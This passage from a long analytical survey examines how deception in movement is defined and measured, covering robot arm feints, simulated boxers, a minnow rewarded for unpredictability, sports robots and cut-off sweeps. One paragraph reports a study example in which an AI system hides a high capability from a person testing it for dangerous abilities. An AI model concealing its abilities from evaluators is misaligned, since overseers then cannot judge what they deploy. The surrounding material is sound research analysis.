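| Advice from a nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in people's ratings, and one of 0.37 for about 14%. The combined measure had an advantage because Abdulhai and colleagues chose its weights by regression. Of the two simple measures, damage to the listener's beliefs matched people's ratings more closely than loss to the listener in all three situations. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) similarly reports that a measure of how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth agreed best with human judgements across its tasks.

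All of this evidence comes from studies of conversation, not movement, and people may judge a feint differently from a house seller's evasions.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts differ on the original reach. The observer would have gone left without watching, because left is the goal 60% of the time, and he also goes left after watching the curve. When the robot is reaching for the right bottle, he scores 0 either way, so his task regret is zero and the robot counts as neutral. But by Ward and colleagues' definition the robot has deceived him, because he would have gone right if it had reached directly.

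The table adds three variations. In all of them, the observer takes movements at face value and would have reached for the right-hand bottle if he had not watched the robot. In the last, the right-hand bottle is leaking acid, he would lose 20 points by touching it, and the robot curves left to draw his hand away.

| Reach for the right bottle | Ward and colleagues | Task regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | Deceptive | 0 (neutral) |
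| Curve draws the observer away from the right | Deceptive | 10 (deceptive) |
| Jar forces the curve, and the robot gains nothing | Not deceptive | 10 (deceptive) |
| Curve keeps the observer away from acid | Deceptive | −10 (altruistic) |

Cases like the last one may matter on roads. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) considers self-driving cars that show their intentions to other drivers on an external display. A car could display a false intention so that an aggressive driver speeds up and clears the crossing point sooner. The driver's false belief would make them safer by leaving a larger gap between the two vehicles.

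The first row depends on what we compare the curve with. Over many reaches, the observer in the original game averages 6 points whether he watches the robot or not. If the robot always reached directly, he would average 10. Abdulhai and colleagues compare the curve with no interaction, while the direct-path test compares it with honest movement. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) has a third baseline, a more sophisticated observer who can recognise the curve as a feint. He would then go right and score 10, so the regret would be 10 and the verdict would match Ward and colleagues'.

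Using belief regret can also change the verdict. An observer who knows that the robot always curves learns nothing from the curve and still gives the left bottle a probability of 0.6. An observer who takes the curve at face value would raise that probability to about 0.94, by the exponential rule from the bottle reach. By belief regret, the robot is neutral towards the first observer and deceptive towards the second, although both observers go left and lose.

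### What exactly does the observer believe?

Ward and colleagues' definition applies only once someone has chosen a proposition. With two bottles, the obvious choice is "the robot wants the left one." Suppose there is a third bottle in the middle, the robot curves left on its way to the right one, and the observer compromises by going for the middle. He has not acted as though the robot wanted the left bottle, so the robot has not deceived him about that. But he has acted as though the robot did not want the right bottle, which is false. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the curve is diversionary deception but not deception targeted at the left bottle.

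Inferring belief from action is unreliable when people have to act on guesses. A goalkeeper facing a penalty often has to dive before knowing where the ball will go. Suppose a kicker's run-up shifts the keeper from 50% to 51% confident that the ball will go left, and he dives left. He would have gone right if he had known the ball was going there, so by this definition he believes it is going left, just as firmly as a keeper who is 99% sure. But if asked, he would probably say he had no idea where it was going.

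Ward and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that when agents have reasons to influence one another's behaviour, the important thing is what they act on. They also concede that a continuous measure might be more precise than a yes-or-no belief. We could require the keeper to be at least 80% sure, for example, but that brings back a cut-off the definition had seemed to avoid. The causal part of the definition does help with a keeper who decides by tossing a coin, because the kicker did not cause his dive, even though it may suggest a false belief.

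Disguise is harder to accommodate. If the robot moves up the middle, the observer may wait to see more and react too late to get the bottle. Had he known which bottle was the goal, he would have moved toward it. By waiting, he acts as though he doesn't know, so he has no false belief and the robot has not deceived him. Yet all three tests would still come out positive, because a direct reach would have sent him to the right, and a robot that gained nothing from his hesitation would not have taken the longer path.

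The regret account can include disguise, but not consistently. If waiting earns the observer 3 points on average, the path up the middle has a regret of 7 if the observer would otherwise have gone right, and −3 if they would have gone left. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) avoids this problem by using a broader definition from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who describe deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". This definition covers both disguise and deceit, and it suits machines that have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. But it lacks the condition that separates someone who is wrong from someone who is unsure.

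### When the actor misunderstands the game

So far the robot and the observer have shared one diagram. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend this kind of model to agents that disagree about what game they are playing. In their example, a person is testing whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly, and can see what those abilities are. The system believes that the person can't see them and is checking for dangerous ones, so it hides a high ability. The person can tell, and refuses to deploy the system. Neither side's diagram alone predicts this outcome, so Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent its own diagram that includes what that agent thinks the others believe.

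This is useful for feints because the robot's intention belongs in its own diagram and the observer's belief belongs in the true one. Suppose the observer has read the robot's software and already knows that it wants the bottle on the right. The robot, unaware of this, curves left, and he goes right. In the robot's diagram, it curves to send him left, so it intends to deceive him. In the true diagram, he never holds a false belief. Ward and colleagues' definition counts this as a failed attempt, while Raffan and colleagues, who define deception in sport by intent alone, would count it as deception.

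### From a policy to a single reach

Each test depends on what would have happened if one thing had been different. In a simulator, we can find this out by rerunning the same reach with one variable changed. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that does this for every possible setting of their small games, but they warn that it may become impractical in larger ones. Someone also has to give the program an honest policy to use as a baseline.

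Although nobody can rerun a penalty kick, researchers could ask a kicker to take many penalties, some against a keeper who has openly promised to dive left, and compare her run-ups. That would show how the promise changes her behaviour on average, but not which of her earlier kicks were deceptive.

Hammond and colleagues explain why even unlimited trials would not settle this. When an agent chooses partly at random, infinitely many underlying mechanisms could produce the same pattern of choices, and each can give a different answer about a particular occasion. Suppose the robot curves on 50 of 100 reaches when the observer can see and on 20 of 100 when he is blindfolded. If every reach that curves when he is blindfolded would also curve when he can see, then being watched explains 30 of the 50. But if the robot would curve on completely different occasions in the two conditions, being watched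 explains all 50. The true number could be anything from 30 to 50, and more trials would not narrow the range.

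## Simulated boxers that feint and a simulated minnow that is hard to predict

Working out what an actor would have done unwatched is hard even in a small game. One simulation run can contain thousands of movements, so researchers who train agents in simulation may prefer a label that a program can apply by itself. Two such labels don't require knowing what the opponent believes. One, used for simulated boxers, depends on the form of the movement. The other, used for a simulated minnow that has to get past a shark, depends on how often a small model fails to predict the minnow's next move.

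### A punch without the contact

Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, observe that most attacks have three phases. In a punch, the boxer moves the fist towards the opponent (stretch-out), makes contact and scores (reward), and pulls the arm back (retract). Because the body has to start and finish in a similar posture, the retraction looks roughly like the stretch-out played backwards. A feint keeps the outward and return movements but leaves out the contact.

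Liu and Peng give three templates for turning a punch into a feint. Consider an invented punch of 24 frames, with 10 for the stretch-out, 4 for the contact and 10 for the retraction. One template cuts out everything between two moments when the body is in a similar position, so that frames 1 to 8 lead straight into frames 17 to 24. Another uses only the stretch-out, playing frames 1 to 8 and then the same frames in reverse. The third uses only the retraction, playing frames 24 back to 17 and then 17 to 24. In each case the fist goes most of the way out and comes back without scoring.

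With templates, the boxers don't have to discover feints by chance, which could take a very long time because a feint is a long sequence of actions rewarded only at the end. A special attack in *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, has the same structure. The player must hold the attack button for 15 steps in a row and then release it while moving. A player pressing buttons at random would do this about 0.001% of the time, and the trained agents hardly ever used it.

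Liu and Peng expect their feints to deceive opponents because the feints consist of pieces of real attacks. That is a reasonable prediction, but the label "feint" is based on the movement's form, so a half-punch that fools nobody still counts as one.

The form also can't show why a boxer pulled back a punch. A boxer who throws a real punch and withdraws it because the opponent has stepped back may move exactly like one who never meant to land it. This causes no confusion in the simulation because the program records when it has used a template, but someone applying the same definition to film of human boxers would have no such record.

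Counting feints would also require cut-offs. Cutting the invented ten-frame stretch-out after each frame gives ten feints from one template, ranging from a two-frame twitch to a punch that stops just before contact. Liu and Peng let their program learn which length works best, but a person counting feints has to decide how long a twitch must be to count. The person must also decide how similar two postures must be for the template that joins the two ends of a punch.

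The printed pseudocode for finding feints is looser than the templates. It joins the beginning of one movement to the end of another wherever the two share an action, without excluding the contact phase or requiring the two movements to be different. Taken literally, it would count a complete punch as a feint.

### The attack that follows

A feint scores nothing on its own, so Liu and Peng always pair it with a follow-up attack. In their example, a boxer fakes a punch to the head, the opponent moves to protect the head, and the boxer hooks to the waist. The program chooses the follow-up first, then searches for a feint that ends in a posture from which the follow-up can start smoothly. For example, a feint that ends with the left foot forward can't lead smoothly into a punch that starts with the right foot forward.

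A feint also has to last the right amount of time. Suppose the opponent's block ends at frame 20, their counterpunch would land at frame 32, and the hook takes 10 frames to land. After a 16-frame feint, the hook lands at frame 26, when the opponent has stopped blocking but has not yet hit back. The hook would arrive during the block if the feint lasted less than 10 frames, and after the counterpunch if it lasted more than 22.

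During a bout, the program considers a feint when a high-scoring attack is physically possible but the boxer's ordinary policy is unlikely to choose it. It simulates the feint, the follow-up and a few further steps, then simulates the ordinary policy for the same length of time. If the feint scores better, the boxer uses it.

The score gives little weight to points earned during the feint and more to points earned by the follow-up. It also includes a bonus for changing the mix of situations and actions in the game. Liu and Peng use this bonus to represent the feint's influence on other players, but other unusual behaviour could earn it too. The score does not measure whether an opponent expected the fake punch to land.

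### One boxer with feints, then one in six

Liu and Peng tested the method in a boxing game with 22 movements from an animation library. They trained the boxers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They repeated the tests with four algorithms that train several agents at once (MADDPG, MASAC, MATD3 and MAD3PG).

In the two-player game, Liu and Peng first trained both boxers without feints for 75,000 iterations. The boxers ended up earning similar rewards with three of the four algorithms. With MASAC, one boxer moved ahead, though not steadily. When Liu and Peng gave feints to only one boxer, it earned clearly more than its opponent with all four algorithms.

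The six-player game had two teams of three and ran for 150,000 iterations. Again, only one boxer could feint, and that boxer earned more than the three opponents with every algorithm. It also earned more than its two teammates, which isn't surprising, since the game rewarded players individually and gave teammates no reason to cooperate.

These rewards are points in the game, without the bonus for unusual behaviour, so they measure success at boxing. The reliability of the gains is less clear. Liu and Peng show them as learning curves without error bars because they consider the differences clear and the exact values not their main concern. But the MASAC boxer moved ahead of an identical player without feints, so training alone can give one player an advantage.

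Even a reliable gain would not show that the feints deceived anyone. The boxer with feints was also the only one with a planner that could simulate two courses of action and choose the better one. Such a planner could help even if the feints misled nobody. To separate the two effects, we could give every boxer the planner, or hide the feints from the opponents, as in the blindfold test. If hiding the feints left the gain unchanged, deception could not explain it.

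### What fell by a factor of 1.98

Liu and Peng also report that feints increased diversity 1.98-fold in a different game, a six-player one based on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The figure is a ratio of two *exploitability* values, where lower is better. Exploitability was about 0.097 for agents without feints and 0.049 for agents with them.

Exploitability measures how much players could gain by changing their policies while everyone else's stayed the same:

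exploitability = Σ [best reward player i could get − reward player i gets now]

where the sum runs over all the players. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In a large game, researchers usually have to estimate the best possible reward. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022), which covers six video games including boxing, does so by training a new opponent to beat each finished agent.

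Rock-paper-scissors shows why a low value is weak evidence of deception. If one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. If the player instead chooses all three equally often, no opponent can gain anything on average. The change makes the player less exploitable without misleading anyone about what she will do.

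Low exploitability does not guarantee diversity. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect have zero exploitability and no variety. Exploitability also does not measure skill. In *FootsiesGym*, one training method beat all its rivals head to head without being significantly harder to exploit, and another beat two rivals but was exploited more consistently than they were.

The 1.98 is even harder to interpret because Liu and Peng calculated exploitability with their own reward model, which includes the bonus for unusual behaviour. Their other measure of diversity, population efficacy, doesn't make the result clearer, because the text describes an improvement but the printed values (0.053 with feints and 0.012 without) show the opposite.

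### A minnow rewarded for being hard to predict

A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability is as unpredictable as the game allows. In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) train agents directly to be unpredictable and treat this as a form of deception.

Researchers sometimes fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates an agent's choices, to explain roughly how a complicated agent behaves. An opponent could build the same kind of model to anticipate the agent. Shymanski and colleagues therefore fit a surrogate during training and reduce the agent's reward when the surrogate predicts it well.

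In their main movement task, a minnow has to cross a flat arena to the opposite wall while a shark tries to intercept it. Both have a limited turning circle. The minnow acts ten times a second for up to ten minutes, or 6,000 steps, and each action sets a speed and a change of heading.

After each episode, the program fits a regression tree to some of the minnow's moves and tests it on others from the same episode. The tree checks a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the shark is nearer than a certain distance, then predicts an action. It checks at most seven conditions per prediction, so it can make at most 128 different predictions. A prediction counts as correct if both parts of the action are within 0.5 of what the minnow did. The deception score is the share of predictions that are wrong.

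The reward at the end of an episode is

R = [(1 − λ) × outcome + λ × (1 − 2A)] × (H − T)

where the outcome is 1 if the minnow reaches the far wall, −1 if it dies and 0 if it merely survives. A is the tree's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and λ is the *deception weight*. H is the maximum number of steps and T is the step at which the episode ended, so the last factor makes the result count for more when the episode is short. The minnow also receives a reward at every step for being close to its goal.

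If the minnow reaches the wall at step 1,000 with λ at 0.5, and the tree predicts 80% of its moves, the minnow earns 0.2 × 5,000, or 1,000. If the tree predicts only 40%, the minnow earns 0.6 × 5,000, or 3,000.

### Why a weight of 0.5 may have done best

Shymanski and colleagues trained minnows with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All four started from the same policy, already trained against increasingly difficult sharks, and then trained for more than 5,000 episodes. The researchers saved seven versions of each minnow and tested each version in 300 new episodes against a shark as fast as the minnow. Minnows trained with a weight of 0.5 most consistently combined a high success rate with a high deception score. Minnows with larger weights tended to be harder to predict but less reliable.

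The 28 versions come from only four training runs, so they are not 28 independent tests of the weights. A second run with the same weight might turn out differently.

Shymanski and colleagues attribute the poor results at high weights to a tension between competence and being hard to model. The reward formula suggests a simpler reason. The table gives the value of the part of the formula in square brackets for a minnow that succeeds or dies, when the tree predicts 10% or 80% of its moves.

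| Deception weight | Succeeds, 10% predicted | Succeeds, 80% predicted | Dies, 10% predicted | Dies, 80% predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.35 | −0.70 |

At a weight of 0.75, an unpredictable death earns more than a predictable success. Leaving aside the step-by-step reward for approaching the goal, an unpredictable minnow also earns more by dying sooner, because H − T is larger in a short episode. Neither can happen at a weight of 0.5 or below, where the bracket is never negative for a success and never positive for a death. The best of the four weights is therefore also the largest at which the formula never rewards dying over succeeding.

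The researchers' other task fits this explanation. An agent crosses a grid to a hidden goal while an observer places obstacles in its way, guided partly by the agent's recent moves. Of nine weights, the best was about 0.8. An agent that fails in the grid has normally run out of time, so H − T is zero and the agent earns nothing, however unpredictable it was.

### More than noise, but perhaps not deception

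A minnow could defeat the tree by moving at random, so Shymanski and colleagues measured the entropy of the minnow's actions, which is higher when its policy spreads its choices more widely. Across all episodes, entropy correlated moderately with the deception score, at about 0.50. When they controlled for the deception weight, the correlation fell to 0.017, effectively zero.

So among minnows trained with the same weight, the more random episodes were not the more deceptive ones. A higher weight could still have made minnows harder to predict by making them more random, because this comparison holds the weight fixed. The researchers also added random noise to the minnow trained with a weight of zero until its average entropy matched that of the minnow trained at 0.5. The noisy minnow did not reach a comparable deception score, so the extra randomness alone probably doesn't explain the result.

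That check depends on the tolerance, though. Suppose the noise in each part of the action has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the tree predicts the average action perfectly. About 97.5% of its predictions will still be within 0.5 on both parts, so the noise will hardly affect the score.

A regular movement can have the opposite effect. Imagine a minnow that turns alternately left and right by 0.6, and a tree whose questions don't distinguish the two kinds of step. The tree predicts the average turn, which is zero, and is wrong every time. The minnow gets the highest possible deception score, although its movement isn't random and a person would spot the pattern at once. If it turned by 0.4 instead, every prediction would count as correct and the score would be zero.

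Shymanski and colleagues varied the deception weight but kept the tolerance at 0.5 for all the minnows. The best weight was also 0.5, but the two values are unrelated. A different tolerance could change both the scores and what the minnows learn, since the tolerance is part of their reward. Rescoring the trained minnows with a different tolerance would show only the effect on the scores.

The matched-noise result still suggests that the minnow's movements have some structure the tree doesn't capture. A deeper tree might capture it, and Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately used shallow models. Complicated behaviour is not necessarily misleading, though. Everyone in the arena knows which wall the minnow wants to reach, so it can create false beliefs only about its route.

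The shark used in the tests can't hold even that belief, because it turns towards the minnow's current position and doesn't predict where the minnow will go next. If the minnow trained at 0.5 survived more often than the one trained at zero, it cannot have done so by making the shark predict wrongly.

The minnow may still have drawn the shark out of position. In one published path, the minnow trained at 0.5 advances briefly towards the shark, weaves gently and slips past, which Shymanski and colleagues compare to baiting. But the minnow trained without a deception reward also draws the shark inwards before turning for the wall. Both paths exploit a shark that always follows, and a minnow can lure such a shark without being hard to predict.

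Labeling a movement by its form can therefore give a different result from labeling it by its unpredictability, and both methods can miss a misleading movement. The table assumes the surrogate has already learned from many examples of the movement.

| Movement | Feint by form? | Hard for the surrogate to predict? | Likely to mislead a newcomer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes to the head, then hooks to the waist, always in the same situation | Yes | No | Yes |
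| Tosses a coin to choose a left or right punch, and completes it | No | Yes | No |
| Bends towards the left door on every walk, then leaves by the right | No | No | Yes |

The walk in the last row gets neither label because it contains no unfinished attack and never varies.

### Robots that play table tennis

Several physical robots now play sports against people. Their developers report varied shots and random guards, but no feints.

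The most successful is Ace, Sony AI's table tennis arm. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that it went on to beat several professionals in early 2026, including Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano.

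Sony's engineers programmed some unpredictability into Ace. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that groups serves by spin and picks the least-used serve from a different group each time, so that opponents have less chance to learn any one serve. During rallies, Ace samples from nine combinations of aim and spin, which Sony AI says makes it less predictable. These methods vary the shots but don't fake any. Because the serve rule changes groups each time, an opponent who recognises one serve can rule out the same kind of spin for the next.

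Ace's training gave it no incentive to learn feints. Dürr and colleagues trained the version that played in 2025 on single shots in simulation, rewarding it for returning the ball in a chosen way. They had no model of how human opponents behave, so they couldn't reward it for winning points or misleading opponents.

Players nevertheless found Ace hard to read. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it in December 2025, said that it "is very hard to predict, and it shows no emotion", according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*. Hirano told Sony AI that Ace moves into place quickly, stops and only then hits the ball, which she found harder to anticipate than a player who hits while moving.

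The engineers had added a training reward for moving early to a good hitting position, to give Ace more time against professionals. The stop that Hirano noticed may be a by-product of that reward. If so, the stop resembles Sampras's serve, though Ace's engineers seem to have wanted a faster robot rather than one that is hard to read.

In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's tactics in a way that leaves more room for deception. Simulated robots played each other and learned where to aim, mainly from who won each point, with no reward for particular tactics. The learned strategy won 89% of points against a player that always aimed at the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random and 73% against one that aimed away from its opponent. A physical robot using the same system then played complete games against a recreational player.

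The program chose its target based on the opponent's position and where it had aimed before, so it could learn to catch an opponent out of position. But it could not learn to fake a stroke, because it chose a target when the opponent hit the ball and kept that target until the stroke was over. The simulated opponents also had no information about each other's rackets or arms, so a fake swing would not have changed where they aimed. They did know where the other robot was standing, so stepping to one side might have misled them.

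People may also try to deceive the robots. *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023), a study of an earlier system, does not model opponents who deliberately conceal a shot or make it confusing, and leaves this for future work.

### Robots that play football and fence

The closest thing to a football feint comes from work on four-legged robots. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes an attacker that waits with the ball until a defender comes closer, and calls this luring. The behaviour emerged in training with two attackers against one defender, and nobody programmed it. But the evidence that it is a lure is the researchers' own description. An attacker that was slow to find a pass could look the same. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the attacker still waited when the defender could not be drawn closer.

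The luring appeared during training, but the examples on physical robots came from one-against-one games, in which an attacker learned to bounce the ball off a wall into the goal. Two-legged robots had already played one-against-one matches in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). That paper lists blocking shots and shielding the ball among the behaviours that emerged, but not feinting.

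In fencing, the most suggestive reports concern fencers that exist only in simulation. *VirtualFencer* (2025) generates a fencer's movements from strategies extracted from videos of real bouts. An expert who fenced against it noticed "check steps" during a long attack and took them as a sign that it understood pacing. The steps may instead have come from the fencers in the videos, who could have had tactical reasons for them that the program lacks. *Learning Optimal Fencing Strategies using Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated MuJoCo Environment* (2026) trains a humanoid fencer through self-play, which would at least rule out copying.

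*Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a game in which a person attacks a target area with a bat and a physical robot only defends it with its own bat. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) includes a hand-written policy for the same kind of game. The policy places the robot's bat between the person's bat and the target, then rotates it by a random angle of up to 25 degrees in either direction. The programmers added this randomness on purpose, and it probably makes the robot's guard harder to anticipate. The policy would score well on a test of unpredictability if the tolerance were small enough, but the robot isn't pretending to do anything else.

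## One set of reaches labelled at every cut-off

A robot's random guard counts as unpredictable only if the chosen tolerance is small enough. Other studies depended on similar choices. Brault and colleagues kept only side-steps that moved the defender at least 5 cm the wrong way, and Shymanski and colleagues accepted any prediction within 0.5 of the minnow's action. The observer models for robot reaches depend on how heavily they weight path cost.

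A threshold sweep relabels the same recordings at each cut-off to test how much the choice of cut-off matters. In their sweeps, Shymanski and colleagues instead varied the reward for being unpredictable, and Savas and colleagues varied how efficient the observer expected the actor to be, both of which changed how the actor moved.

### From 3 to 10 centimetres

We first fix the deception score, so that we can't switch to another if the results disappoint. We then record an honest baseline. Next, we choose a range of cut-offs, label every movement at each one, and report the number of movements labelled deceptive, the hit rate (the share of deceptive movements that get the label) and the false-alarm rate (the share of honest movements that get it). Finally, we check whether each conclusion holds across the whole range.

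In an invented data set, a robot arm reaches 1,200 times for the right-hand bottle of two. Its software shows that 1,000 of the reaches were honest and 200 were meant to mislead. Each reach is scored by how far the hand is, at the halfway point, from a straight path to the bottle. Deviations towards the left-hand bottle, the decoy, are positive. Honest reaches have a mean score of 0 cm and, because the arm is unsteady, a standard deviation of 3 cm. Deceptive reaches have a mean of 8 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

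With a cut-off of 5 cm, an honest reach gets the label if it is more than 1.67 standard deviations above its mean, as about 4.8% are. A deceptive reach gets the label unless it is more than 0.75 standard deviations below its mean, so about 77% get it. The table gives the results as whole numbers of reaches.

| Cut-off | Honest reaches labelled | Deceptive reaches labelled | Total | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
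|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 159 | 179 | 338 | 89.5% | 15.9% |
| 5 cm | 48 | 155 | 203 | 77.5% | 4.8% |
| 8 cm | 4 | 100 | 104 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 10 cm | 0 | 62 | 62 | 31% | 0% |

The total at 3 cm is more than five times the total at 10 cm, but a comparison between sessions can depend less on the cut-off. Suppose that in a second session the arm makes 1,000 honest reaches but only 100 deceptive ones, with the same means and spreads. The totals are then 248, 125, 54 and 31, which are lower than in the first session at every cut-off, so the conclusion that the arm deceived less often holds throughout the range. The size of the difference still depends on the cut-off. At 10 cm the first session has twice as many labelled reaches as the second, which is the true ratio of deceptive reaches, but at 3 cm it has only 1.4 times as many, because both totals include the same 159 false alarms.

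### A correct total made of errors

The 5 cm cut-off gives a total of 203 deceptive reaches, close to the true 200, only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. It labels 48 honest reaches as deceptive and misses 45 deceptive ones.

A cut-off of 6 cm produces the fewest wrong labels, with 23 false alarms and 62 misses, but it labels only 161 reaches as deceptive. The 5 cm cut-off gives the best estimate of how often the arm deceives, but it mislabels more reaches. Someone who wants to replay the deceptive reaches to test observers needs the individual labels to be right, and an accurate total doesn't show that they are.

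The cancellation also depends on how common deception is. If the arm had made 20 deceptive reaches instead of 200, but moved the same way in its honest reaches and its feints, the same 5 cm cut-off would have labelled about 63 reaches as deceptive, more than three times the true number.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to label whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and shifted the estimated rate by only 4 percentage points. The paper notes that this small shift is little evidence of how reliable any single label is.

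### Correcting the count

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate, and explained how to adjust it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the adjustment from the two ways in which a positive result can arise. In the terms used here:

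observed share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

At 3 cm, the observed share is 338/1,200, or 0.282. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.159 leaves 0.123, and dividing by 0.736 gives 0.167, which is 200 of the 1,200 reaches. At 10 cm, the observed share is 0.052, and dividing by 0.31 also gives 0.167. The correction also recovers 200 reaches at the other two cut-offs.

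It was almost bound to work here, because we calculated the error rates from the same reaches whose true labels we had. Anyone with those labels could count the deceptive reaches directly. In practice, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes about AI judges, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a separate set of cases with known labels.

For movement, we can get the false-alarm rate from the honest baseline. The hit rate is harder to get because we need movements that we already know are deceptive. A robot's software may record which movements those are, but we have no such record for a rugby player. We could ask the player to feint, but feints made on request may be bigger than those in a match.

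Suppose somebody estimated the arm's hit rates from a demonstration in which its feints averaged 10 cm instead of 8 cm. The corrected totals would be 184 at 3 cm, 172 at 5 cm, 144 at 8 cm and 124 at 10 cm. All are too low, and they fall as the cut-off rises. With the right error rates, the corrected total should be about the same at every cut-off, so a steady fall suggests that the demonstration feints were unlike the real ones. A sweep is therefore worth running on the corrected totals as well as the raw ones.

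Even unbiased estimates of the error rates can leave much uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

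*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the hit rate is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a small number. For the arm, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes 1.4 points after correction at the 3 cm cut-off and 3.2 points at 10 cm. A strict cut-off produces almost no false alarms, but correcting its count depends heavily on knowing how many feints it misses.

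Inaccurate error rates can also produce impossible answers. If we wrongly set the false-alarm rate at 3 cm to 30%, the corrected total would be −37 deceptive reaches. In the catalogue study, the false-positive rate for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. We would easily notice a negative count, but we could miss an error that turned 200 into 150.

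### Two actors who change places

A sweep is most informative when the cut-off decides who comes first. Suppose actor A makes 100 feints of about 5 cm, all between 4.5 and 5.5 cm, and actor B makes 40 feints of about 12 cm, all between 11 and 13 cm. (These figures are also invented, and we can ignore false alarms.)

At a cut-off of 3 cm, A has 100 deceptions and B has 40. At 8 cm, A has none and B still has 40. A researcher using only the 3 cm cut-off would call A the more deceptive actor, and one using only the 8 cm cut-off would say that A never deceives.

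Neither cut-off is wrong. A feints more often and B feints more strongly, but a single count can't show both. Adding up the distances doesn't help much either, since the totals are almost the same (about 500 cm for A and about 480 cm for B) even though the actors behave very differently. Reporting both the number and the size of each actor's feints is better.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can make this case worse. At 8 cm, the cut-off catches 40 of the 140 feints made by the two actors together, a hit rate of 29%. If we apply that rate to each actor, the corrected count is 0 for A and 140 for B. The combined total is right, but we have moved all of A's feints to B. Edwards and colleagues say that when error rates differ between groups, each group needs its own error rates. Here the hit rates would be 100% for B and zero for A. With no false alarms either, A's corrected count would be zero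 divided by zero, so the 8 cm labels contain no information about how often A feints.

### Counting swings within one reach

So far each reach has counted at most once. If an actor swings towards the decoy, comes back and swings again, we need rules for when one swing ends and another starts.

Suppose a camera measures the hand's deviation towards the decoy ten times a second and records these values in centimetres:

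1, 2, 6, 7, 4, 6, 8, 6, 2, 1, 6, 2, 1, 6, 7, 6, 1, 0

If a swing is any unbroken run of readings above 5 cm, there are four. But a single reading of 4 cm separates the first two, and a person watching would probably see them as one swing with a slight wobble.

One remedy is to use separate levels for the start and end of a swing. For example, a swing could start when the deviation rises above 5 cm and end only when it drops below 3 cm. The dip to 4 cm would then no longer end the first swing, which leaves three swings.

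Another remedy is to require a swing to last at least 0.2 seconds. This removes the lone reading of 6 cm in the middle of the record, which could be a camera error, and leaves two swings. But it would also remove a real feint shorter than 0.2 seconds.

We can also merge swings that are close together, on the grounds that an observer would experience them as one. Suppose we merge swings no more than 0.2 seconds apart. If we do this before applying the minimum duration, the lone reading links the swings on either side of it, and the whole record becomes one swing. If we apply the minimum duration first, that reading is removed and the two remaining swings, half a second apart, stay separate. The order in which we apply the rules therefore changes the count as much as the rules themselves do.

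| Rule | Swings |
|---|---|
| Above 5 cm | 4 |
| Starts above 5 cm, ends below 3 cm | 3 |
| The same, lasting at least 0.2 seconds | 2 |
| The same, after merging swings up to 0.2 seconds apart | 1 |

When we label whole reaches, raising the cut-off can never increase the total, but when we count swings, it can. Under the simplest rule, this record has three swings at a cut-off of 3 cm, four at 5 cm and one at 7.5 cm. The count rises at 5 cm because that cut-off splits one long swing in two. Anyone who sees such a rise in a sweep should look at the recordings before concluding anything about deception.

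### Goalkeepers who expect a fake

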